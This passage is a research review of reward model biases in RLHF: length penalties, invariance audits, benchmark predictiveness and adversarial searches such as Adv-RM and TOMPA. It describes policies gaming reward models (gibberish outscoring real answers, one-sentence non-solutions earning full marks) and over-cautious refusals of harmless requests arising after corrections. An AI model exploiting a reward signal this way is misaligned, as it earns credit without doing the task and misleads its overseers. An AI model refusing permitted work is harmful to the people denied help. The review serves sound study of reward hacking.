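Lamparth and colleagues cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which studied images with more than one shortcut. Compared with ordinary training, methods that reduced reliance on a labelled shortcut increased reliance on the unlabelled one. But accuracy improved on images that lacked both shortcuts.

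Experiments in *MiMu* (2025) added shortcuts instead of removing them. The classifiers learned from images in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the class, and were tested on images in which these cues were randomized. Classifiers trained with only the background shortcut generalized worst, and those trained with only the watermark generalized best. Those trained with both were in between, and relied less on the background than those trained with the background shortcut alone. Removing the watermark from data with both shortcuts would therefore make the classifier worse, while removing the background shortcut would make it better. If reward models behave similarly, removing a weak nuisance feature could make them worse.

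*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, proposes that future research measure how these shortcuts influence one another.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a reward model experiment that looks similar. Researchers reweighted preference pairs to improve a Gemma 2 9B reward model's results on RM-Bench, and its accuracy on one set of easy safety items fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced the influence of these pairs, and the reward model came to favor short refusals of harmless requests. It may have replaced one nuisance feature with another or lost useful information about when a long answer is better. The researchers did not train a policy with this reward model, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown.

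### Agreement takes fewer words

A length correction could also affect sycophancy. To see how length and sycophancy are related, Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behavior.

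Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0 characters). They were probably shorter because agreement needs less explanation than criticism. Endorsing answers were shorter in six of the eight models.

The association depends on how one measures sycophancy. The dataset also includes each model's verdict of at fault or not at fault. Answers from models that absolved the author were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval included zero. The two measures agreed on 72% of answers. The verdict came from a separate query, so only the endorsement label describes the text whose length was measured.

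These data suggest that a reward for brevity would favor endorsement, but they don't show that it would make a policy more sycophantic. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy hardly changed. That test used factual questions and pushback instead of personal stories. The starting model also already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which left less room for an increase.

Longer answers can be more or less sycophantic, depending on the setting. Lamparth and colleagues report that fine-tuning models for warmth made them more sycophantic and shortened their average answer from 877 to 734 characters. But they also cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that training a policy to exploit a reward model's bias toward either verbosity or sycophancy increased the other as well. Penalizing length could therefore raise sycophancy in one setting and lower it in another. To predict which, developers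 need to measure the correlation between the two across their own policy's answers to the same prompt.

### Other length penalties

According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of length penalty with a different reinforcement learning method, a different reward model and three policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. The penalty therefore didn't prevent overoptimization in these larger models either.

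This is limited evidence for substitution because the refusals are documented with examples, without a count to compare with the unpenalized policy. The penalty may have made refusals more common, or they may have been just as common before and become more noticeable once the answers were shorter.

In the testbed of *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues added a length penalty to reinforcement learning with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy. In pilot runs of 150 steps, they chose a penalty strength that kept answers at 230 tokens, close to the starting policy's 240. By step 600, answers had shrunk to 152 tokens with that penalty and grown to 420 without it.

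After training with the penalty, the final policy had a judge win rate of 0.604 against the starting policy, averaged over two seeds. Policies trained with no intervention averaged 0.666 over three seeds. Training with the penalty still improved the policy, but by less than training without it.

The loss could come from bias substitution or from missing content, since the answers ended up about a third shorter than the starting policy's. Wang and colleagues tested for invented details and sycophancy only in the runs without the penalty, so the results don't distinguish the two explanations. They do show that a short pilot can't settle how strong a length penalty should be. Length was also associated with only 22% of the unbacked reward in this pairing of policy and proxy, so even a perfect length correction would have left the policy many other ways to raise its score.

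### Filtering features without naming them

If the trouble comes from correcting one feature at a time, a more general filter might avoid it. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed such a filter, called InfoRM. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers with some random noise and computes the score from this code. The loss is

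−log σ(r_winner − r_loser) + c · (KL_winner + KL_loser)

Each KL term measures how far the distribution of an answer's code is from a fixed normal distribution. The code can carry information only by departing from that distribution, so every detail the reward model keeps increases the KL penalty. Details that don't help predict the preference label increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

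The filter can only remove what is irrelevant to the labels. If annotators chose answers because they were longer, length helps to predict their choices, so training favors keeping it in the code. InfoRM is therefore better suited to accidental patterns in a dataset than to biases that the annotators share.

Miao and colleagues trained policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. With InfoRM, it no longer fell on the helpfulness prompts, but it still fell on the harmlessness prompts, though by less. GPT-4 also compared answers from Llama 3 8B policies trained with each reward model. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred the InfoRM policy's answers in 40.5% of comparisons and the other policy's in 20.1%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 69.2%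 and 6.5%. The rest were ties.

To find reward hacking, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and verbose or repetitive text. The answers it flagged had codes far from those of the starting policy's answers. Adding a penalty for this distance during training reduced the remaining problems on harmlessness prompts. For the Llama 3 policy, InfoRM plus the penalty won 43.6% of harmlessness comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 17.9%.

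Miao and colleagues show that the policy doesn't always turn to another gross fault, since they used GPT-4 to check for several faults and the win rate on helpfulness prompts held up. But their checks are poorly suited to detecting small shifts like those in the GRPO experiment. An answer that states 84% confidence instead of 80% would hardly look like an outlier, and they didn't instruct GPT-4 to check for overconfidence.

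### How general is the effect?

Under the covariance rule, almost any correction should shift some other features. The forecasting runs in the previous section also showed such shifts, with different models and retrained reward models, so the effect isn't limited to length penalties.

The movement can also be very small. Crome is the method that trains on rewritten answers and ties. Lamparth and colleagues report that answers selected with it under best-of-n refused harmless requests only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected with the ordinary reward model, at every n tested. This is one of the few measurements of an untargeted feature after training for invariance, but it covers a single policy and a weak search, and it doesn't include confidence.

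There is much less evidence for harmful substitution than for movement. The clearest case is the GRPO experiment, which used one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The harm was clear only at the strongest penalty. Larger models might know enough to give short answers without losing accuracy, or they might find more ways to raise the score. Besides length, the experiment tracked only confidence and sycophancy, so it could have missed changes in formatting, politeness or refusals. A more direct test would train the same policy against an ordinary reward model, a penalized one and one trained to ignore length, then match the answers on average length and compare their accuracy and confidence.

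## Can a test on fixed data show that an invariance will hold?

Theorists have shown that testing a corrected reward model on an audit distribution cannot, in general, guarantee how an optimized policy will behave. Such a guarantee would save developers a lot of work, because scoring a fixed set of answers is much easier than training a policy. Benchmark scores still give some information about the policy, more for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

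### A small average error can cost a lot

Theorists measure the damage from a faulty reward model as regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small average error on the training distribution doesn't in general imply small regret. Even with a KL penalty, regret can still be large when the optimized policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

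The odds rule shows how this can happen to an invariance. Suppose bullets add 2 points to one kind of answer, which the reference policy writes once in a million times, and don't change the score of any other answer. The average error is 0.000002 points, and a test on 10,000 random answers has a 99% chance of missing the exception. If all other answers score the same, optimization at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the exception by e^20, about 485 million, so it makes up 99.8% of the policy's output.

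Stronger conditions do give guarantees. If the reward model's score is within ε of the true reward on every possible answer, then every policy's average score is within ε of its average true reward. The policy that maximizes average score minus a KL penalty is then at most 2ε below the best policy, when both are judged by average true reward minus that penalty. Nobody can check this condition for a language model, because it covers answers that nobody has seen.

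A test on fixed data can also bound the error after optimization if there is a limit on how far the policy moves. If optimization makes no answer more than M times as probable as it was in the test data, the average error grows at most M-fold. In best-of-n, M is at most n, so a reward model with an average error of 0.01 on the reference policy's answers has an average error of at most 0.16 on the answers that best-of-16 selects. For the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β, M can approach exp(range/β), where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores for a prompt. With a range of 5 points and β = 0.1, M can approach e^50, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

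Developers can also estimate the effect of optimization without training anything, by weighting the reference policy's answers by exp(score/β), as Aouad and colleagues did. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy favors answers that the reference policy rarely writes. In the example above, 10,000 samples would usually contain no exceptions to weight.

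### Four outcomes behind identical test results

A correction to a reward model can have four outcomes: success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues prove a broader result, that no statistic computed on the audit distribution can always tell these outcomes apart, even if it uses the true reward along with the original score, the corrected score and the listed features. This includes ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations between score and length.

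The proof is a worked example with three features, here called length, confidence and quality. On the audit distribution, they are independent and normally distributed. The true reward is quality alone. The original score is length + confidence + quality, and the correction subtracts length. Lamparth and colleagues pair the same reward model with each of four reference policies, which differ in how the features are correlated in their answers.

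The audit results are the same in all four cases, because nothing in the audit depends on the reference policy. The outcomes differ. By the covariance rule with β = 1, each feature's average moves by minus its correlation with length in the reference policy's answers. The changes in standard deviations are as follows (the proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.25):

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
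|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by one standard deviation in every row, so measuring the length of the policies' answers wouldn't separate the outcomes either.

The corrected score in this example does not depend on length for any possible answer, so the invariance holds in all four cases. The policy still gets worse in two of them. A developer who had a mathematical proof of invariance would therefore still not know whether the correction helps.

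Confidence falls in the substitution row. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution, so their label covers more than a policy exploiting a new feature. The proof doesn't depend on the direction of the change, because confidence would rise by the same amount if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5.

### What an existence proof leaves open

The theorem shows that four such reference policies exist. It doesn't estimate how often real audits mislead, and it is compatible with a benchmark that predicts the outcome correctly nine times out of ten. But it does mean that an audit can't guarantee success, however many answers, labels or features developers add, unless they also know something about the reference policy.

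The proof also requires an audit distribution that differs from the reference policy's answers. If the audit answers came from the reference policy, they would show the correlations in the table, and the reweighting method could recover the outcome from enough samples. But public benchmarks are not built for one particular policy. For example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from 20 models and from human writers.

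Correlations of 0.5 are not extreme, but the zero correlations in the table are a special case. With any correlation between length and confidence in this example, the correction changes confidence, so the outcome can't be a clean success. By the strict definition, clean successes would almost never occur with real features. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within the margin of error. The verdict therefore depends on the size of the study, because a small study has wide margins and can miss a real change. Tracking many features creates the opposite problem, false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one appears to change when none did. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms so that they miss fewer real changes.

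### A correction can depend on the test answers

The example above has a linear score, for which the measured weight on length is the same on any set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues also analyze a score with a curve in it:

length + confidence + quality + length²

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The correction fits a linear combination of the three features to the scores on the audit answers and subtracts the length term. If the audit answers are about as long as the reference policy's, the fitted weight on length is 1.0. Subtracting the length term brings the measured weight to zero, so the corrected reward model passes the audit. But the score still includes length², which gives an answer three standard deviations longer than average 9 extra points.

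If the audit answers are on average 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the fitted weight is −1.4, because longer answers score lower in that range. Subtracting a negative weight adds a reward for length, so the second correction increases the bias it was supposed to remove. Lamparth and colleagues applied both corrections with the same reference policy and β. Because longer answers happened to be slightly better in this example, the first correction lowered quality by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.14.

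### What the policies' own answers add

A second theorem describes a test that does distinguish the four outcomes. Developers optimize one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare the two policies' answers. They must measure how average true quality changes, and how the average of every nuisance feature that the correction didn't target changes. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes. The correction succeeded if quality rises and the other nuisance features stay the same on average, and the other combinations correspond to the other three outcomes.

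The theorem is true almost by definition, but it shows which measurements an ordinary benchmark lacks. It also applies to DPO, since it doesn't depend on how the two policies were produced.

The measurements also have limits. A judge has to stand in for the true reward, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend one that is independent of the reward being optimized. The measurements cover only the listed features and rely on averages, which can hide a change. With the curved score above and β = 4, the variance in answer length is twice as high under the optimal policy as under the reference policy. The correction doesn't reduce this increase at all, and comparing average lengths would not reveal it.

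Nor does the test check the invariance itself, which would require rescoring edited answers, as Wang and colleagues did when they removed formatting.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the length calibration and the linear probe, Lamparth and colleagues found the drop in their own retests. Another twelve reported that the policy's quality improved but didn't report the other nuisance features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers.

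The corrections may still have worked. For the twelve works that reported better policies, the missing evidence is mostly about whether the success was clean or contaminated, and many developers would accept either. Lamparth and colleagues consider harmful substitution possible in these cases too, but they define it as lowering quality, so the reported improvement would have to be an error, for instance because the judge shared a bias with the reward model. The thirteen works that didn't measure a policy give much weaker support for their corrections.

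Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction do the following:

- Use the reward model in best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run, and report the changes in quality and in the untargeted features. These should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.
- Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, because ranking accuracy misses changes of scale.
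- Fit the correction on more than one kind of audit data, such as human labels and AI labels, and check whether the outcome changes.

Their own GRPO experiment falls short of this standard, since it used a single reference policy.

The suggested test, best-of-n or a short run, looks too lenient. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, one proxy's excess reward for formatting appeared only late in reinforcement learning, and in the forecasting experiments the early quality ranking of the edited reward models later largely reversed. A correction could therefore pass the test and still fail in a full training run. The safest test is as long as the planned run, which removes much of the saving.

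Policy tests are also hard to interpret. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes them as expensive and noisy, with results that may depend on the training algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of compute. If human approval is both the training signal and the final measure, the same mistakes can affect both.

### How well benchmark scores predict policies

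The theorems concern guarantees, but a developer choosing between reward models may be content with a test that is usually right. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they optimized one policy on the proxy and another on the gold reward, then divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's. They compared this ratio with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench.

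Lamparth and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n, 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, and 0.67 for PPO with a moderate penalty. Accuracy was therefore useful, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in label noise. If all ten had learned to reward length, the gold reward would have rewarded it too, and longer answers would have counted as better. Reward models that differ in their nuisance features could be harder to rank by accuracy.

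Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by about 0.05 at most. The most predictive pairs contrasted middling answers with worse ones for best-of-n, and very good answers with middling ones for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring answers. Predictions for single subjects could be much worse. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts under best-of-n, but at only 0.15 under PPO.

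Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply if a reward model's only fault were random noise, with normal distributions for both quality and noise. Their formula simplifies. An accuracy of a then corresponds to a correlation between score and quality of

cos(π(1 − a))

At 80% accuracy the correlation is 0.81, so each standard deviation gained in score should raise quality by 0.81 standard deviations, however strong the optimization. Some of the reward models tested clearly departed from this pattern. As best-of-n selection became stronger, quality hardly fell with one gold reward but fell with another for almost every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

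The two matched proxies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* also depart from it. They were about 80% accurate, so noise alone should have left roughly a fifth of the proxy gain unbacked, but reinforcement learning left at least 41% unbacked.

### Best-of-n is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues found the strongest relationship between reward models' scores on fixed data and their results when used for selection. They scored 113 reward models on their test of 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. They also used each model for best-of-16 selection on seven other benchmarks, mainly in maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between test score and average best-of-16 result was 0.87. This fits the bound above, since selection from 16 draws can raise the average error at most 16-fold.

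With PPO, the relationship between test scores and policy performance mostly disappeared. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Policies trained with very low-scoring reward models performed worse. But among reward models that suited the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show whether performance declined later in training.

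Some reward models with high test scores gave the policy little or no improvement. Performance dropped most when the reward model and the policy started from different models, and lowering the KL penalty didn't remove the drop. The mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same pretrained base as the Tulu policy but different later training. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO.

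This seems to conflict with *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where Qwen and Llama proxies left similar unbacked shares for a given policy. However, those proxies were all trained on answers written by the starting policies, while the reward models in the PPO experiments were trained on general preference datasets. Training on answers like the policy's may matter more than the reward model's family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly argues against trusting benchmark accuracy because, during policy training, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts.

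The earlier study *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has become a standard example of benchmark scores failing to predict policy quality. Of its four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest PPO policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. Lamparth and colleagues cite this reversal but add that the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, that each policy came from a single run, and that the runs with larger reward models used a lower KL penalty. Malik and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that reward models with different scores train about equally good policies, which is the safer reading when the differences are this small.

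A reward model can also improve in ways its accuracy doesn't show. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment, also a single run, in which Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to respond more consistently to similar instructions. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but human raters judged the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, up from 50.9%.

One reason for such gaps is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Swapping two bad answers that the policy will soon stop writing does little harm, but overrating a bad answer that the policy can easily learn to write is harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking errors by the harm they do during training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted scores usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still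 be weak.

### Accuracy is not a measure of invariance

All these studies relate benchmark scores to a policy's general performance, not to how much the policy will exploit length, formatting or tone. A reward model can rank answers well and still depend on such features. In mid-2025 the Skywork Llama 8B reward model had the highest score on RewardBench 2, 84.1%. Fein and colleagues tested it and four other reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

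One subset of RewardBench 2 comes close to an invariance test. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that each have several equally good answers. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. The score on this subset was less closely related to best-of-16 results than the overall score. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of benchmarks, since none of the seven directly measures whether a model treats equally good answers alike.

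## What does a deliberate search for high-scoring bad answers find?

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still badly overrate answers the benchmark doesn't include. Some researchers therefore search for such answers, using the reward model's scores as a guide. One confirmed example refutes the claim that the reward model never overrates a bad answer, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary policy would write such an answer.

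### Answers on which two reward models disagree

An automated search needs some way to recognize that a high-scoring answer is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attack policy that maximizes

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), subject to r₁(x, y) > T(x)

Here r₁ is the score from the target reward model and r₂ is the score from the second one, both rescaled to the same mean and spread. T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to prompt x. The attack policy is therefore rewarded for answers that the second model scores very low and the target still scores above T(x).

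Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the target. In a test with a gold reward model, giving the two scores equal weight cut the success rate from 93% to 16%. With equal weights, the policy can also succeed by finding answers that get high but unequal scores from the two models. Without the threshold T(x), the attack never succeeded.

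An attack succeeds if the target scores the attack policy's answer higher than another answer to the same prompt, but people or a gold reward rate it lower. For the gold reward test, Bukharin and colleagues added a stricter definition. The target had to score the answer above the starting policy's average, and the gold reward had to score it almost two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM met this definition on all the held-out prompts. A policy that optimized only the target's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, met it on 1.3% of them.

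They then attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. Four people judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method produced them, and two language models judged a larger set. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Ordinary overoptimization, human judges |
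|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

With so few pairs, most of the human figures have a standard error of 5 or 6 points, but the gap between the attack and ordinary overoptimization is far larger. The Llama 405B judge missed most of the successful attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, so an experiment that relied on this judge would have made that reward model look much safer than it was.

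Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. Some attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models.

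The lack of transfer suggests that these flaws come from the individual reward models rather than from something common to all preference data. But the search produced part of this result. Llama-Nemotron 70B was the second reward model in the attacks on the other two, so the search selected answers that it scored low, and those attacks could hardly have worked on it. The lack of transfer from the 70B model to the 340B model is better evidence.

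### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's attack policy starts as an ordinary chatbot and mostly writes readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction with a method called TOMPA. The attack policy writes an answer, and a fixed substitution replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with an unrelated one. The reward model scores the scrambled text, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty makes the policy more likely to write answers whose scrambled versions score highly. Because the scrambled text is worthless as an answer, any high score must be an error, so TOMPA needs no second reward model.

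Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted the Skywork Llama 8B reward model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They tested the attack on 100 prompts, with eight texts for each.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | +43.78 | 100% |

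Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 26 points implies odds of more than 100 billion to one that the gibberish is the preferred answer. Another substitution was also effective, averaging +33.64 and beating GPT-5's answer 97.6% of the time. Both kinds of substitution also worked against a Skywork reward model built on Qwen, where 93% and 98% of the texts beat GPT-5's answers.

None of the 800 random-token texts used as a control beat GPT-5's answer, which puts the share of random texts that would do so below about 0.4%. This rules out the explanation that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar, a flaw developers could discover by scoring a few random strings. The reward model would pass such a test because it gives almost all gibberish a low score, yet the search still found gibberish that scores high. The low scores before training also rule out the scrambling itself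 as the cause of the high scores.

Whether a text fools the reward model can depend on its length. With the second substitution, the average score fell from above +30 to about +7, well below GPT-5's, when Zhang and colleagues cut the texts from the full 2,048 tokens to 1,792. The attack policy had probably tuned its text to the maximum length that training allowed.

### Reward models that score reasoning steps

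Process reward models, which are used mainly for mathematics, score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests three of them with progressively stronger methods: edited solutions, then a targeted search for tokens that raise the score, and finally ordinary reinforcement learning. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Process reward model | Average change after rephrasing | Score of unseen solutions, without and with the added tokens | Score reached in reinforcement learning | Accuracy of that policy |
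|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | not tested | 0.31 and 0.92 | above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Skywork 7B | −0.02 | 0.32 and 0.38 | not tested | – |
| Qwen 7B | −0.01 | 0.29 and 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

In the first test, style barely affected the reward models' scores. Rephrasing a solution, making it wordier or more concise, or reordering a step changed the average score by at most 0.04. The models detected damaged reasoning less reliably. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, the average score fell by 0.85 with the Qwen model and 0.45 with the Skywork model. An unfounded assumption in the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 with Qwen and 0.15 with Skywork. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but their averages contradict their discussion on which model detected the mismatch more often.

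The second test used the reward model's gradients to choose 100 tokens that raise the scores of eight flawed solutions, then added the same tokens to eight solutions to problems from another year. The tokens tripled the small Skywork model's average score, barely raised the larger Skywork model's, and slightly lowered the Qwen model's. Only one of the three models failed badly, and eight solutions is a very small test set.

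In the third test, which used no attacker, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with the process reward as its only reward. With the small Skywork model, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen model, which had resisted the targeted search, the policy reached a perfect score within 100 steps by writing one sentence that announced a step-by-step solution and then stopping. The Qwen model checks an answer for its first wrong step, and this sentence contains no wrong step.

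To see how much of the small Skywork model's reward came from style, they had the trained policy's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The starting policy had averaged 0.246, so rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, but little of it can have come from correct reasoning, because the policy's accuracy was so low.

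Rephrasing lowered scores by 0.02 points on the fixed solutions, which were scored by the 7B Skywork model, and by 0.169 on the optimized policy's solutions, which were scored by the 1.5B one. The larger drop could mean that the invariance failed under optimization, but the smaller model may have been sensitive to style from the start. Running the first test on the smaller model, or rephrasing the starting policy's solutions too, would help distinguish these explanations. The problems were also so hard for this policy that it had little chance of earning reward by solving them, which probably made exploitation more likely than it would be on easier problems.

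Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen model, which usually detected wrong numbers. In training, it failed by giving full marks to an answer with no mathematics to check.

### Can an ordinary policy reach these answers?

A successful attack proves that a bad answer with a high score exists. A policy trained with a KL penalty may still never produce it, because the policy would have to sample the answer during training, and the score would have to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. TOMPA turns the penalty off, and the text it scores is nothing like a chatbot's writing.

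Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured this gap for one reward model, Starling 7B. They searched token by token for the highest-scoring input they could find, then computed the log probability that Llama 2 7B Chat would write it, which was about −1,340. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference policy, but its average score would be just 0.026 points higher. Kwa and colleagues note that the policy could gain far more reward at the same distance by favoring the best of its ordinary answers. TOMPA's texts are about fifteen times as long as this answer and probably even less likely.

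But some worthless answers are easy to find. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one by accident while training a policy with a language model, Qwen2.5 72B, as the judge. The judge checked whether the policy's answer to each question matched a correct reference answer. In one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had learned to write only a phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge kept accepting it.

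Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty answers of this kind, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of reasoning questions. On average, the Qwen judge accepted them 66.8% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Claude 4. These judges answer yes or no, so the rates don't apply to reward models that give a numerical score. However, the Qwen process reward model failed in almost the same way.

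A policy can easily learn to give only an introductory phrase as its answer, because language models often begin with one and the policy only has to learn to stop there. Even if the reference policy stops there once in a million answers, a policy that always does so is only about 14 nats away from it. The reinforcement learning runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* moved more than 100 nats from their starting policies. Whether a policy can reach an answer therefore depends less on how bad the answer is than on how unlikely it is under the reference policy.

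Fluent text that a reward model misjudges lies between these extremes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for such text by building an answer one token at a time. At each step, the search considers only the tokens to which a chosen policy assigns the highest probability, and picks among them using the reward model's score. For two reward models trained on safety data, this produced readable answers that the models scored incorrectly.

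Compared with simpler methods, the search did best at finding good answers that the reward model underrates, which do less harm during optimization than overrated bad ones. To find overrated bad answers, Pathmanathan and Huang took the likely tokens from a policy trained on reversed preferences. The resulting answers are therefore plausible for a badly behaved model, but not necessarily for the reference policy that developers would start from.

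In Adv-RM, policies trained only to maximize the target's score, as in ordinary training, produced answers that people judged worse in 18% to 24% of pairs, compared with 79% to 100% for the attack. In the gold reward test, many of the overoptimized answers were good apart from small quirks such as too much formatting. The difference makes sense because the attack rewards a policy for answers that the second model scores lower, and ordinary training does not. However, the lower rates come from runs of 240 steps, and a longer run or a more capable policy might find more of the serious failures.

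### Are these the features that reward models learn to ignore?

Most methods for training invariance start from a short list of known biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) targets attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style features, including length and paragraph count. The failures that Adv-RM and TOMPA found are not on such lists, except for missing punctuation, which is close to formatting.

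Most of these answers expose problems other than a failure of invariance. A reward model that gives a high score to a repeated prompt is insensitive to quality, because the text contains no answer. The invariance condition doesn't apply to TOMPA's gibberish, which has no plain version with the same content. A reward model could be perfectly invariant to length, formatting and tone on every meaningful answer and still give these texts a score of +43.78.

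The attacked models may still respond to length or formatting. Adv-RM was unlikely to find a bias that both of its reward models share, because an answer that exploits such a bias also scores high on the second model, and the objective subtracts eight to twelve times that score. The excess formatting appeared under ordinary overoptimization, which doesn't subtract a second model's score.

Searches with a different design do find familiar biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used an automated search to recover known biases, and also found that the Skywork Llama 8B model often gives higher scores to responses with redundant spacing and made-up content. Besides their results on length and hedging, Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy still affects strong reward models and that these models also give higher scores to the writing styles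 of particular language models.

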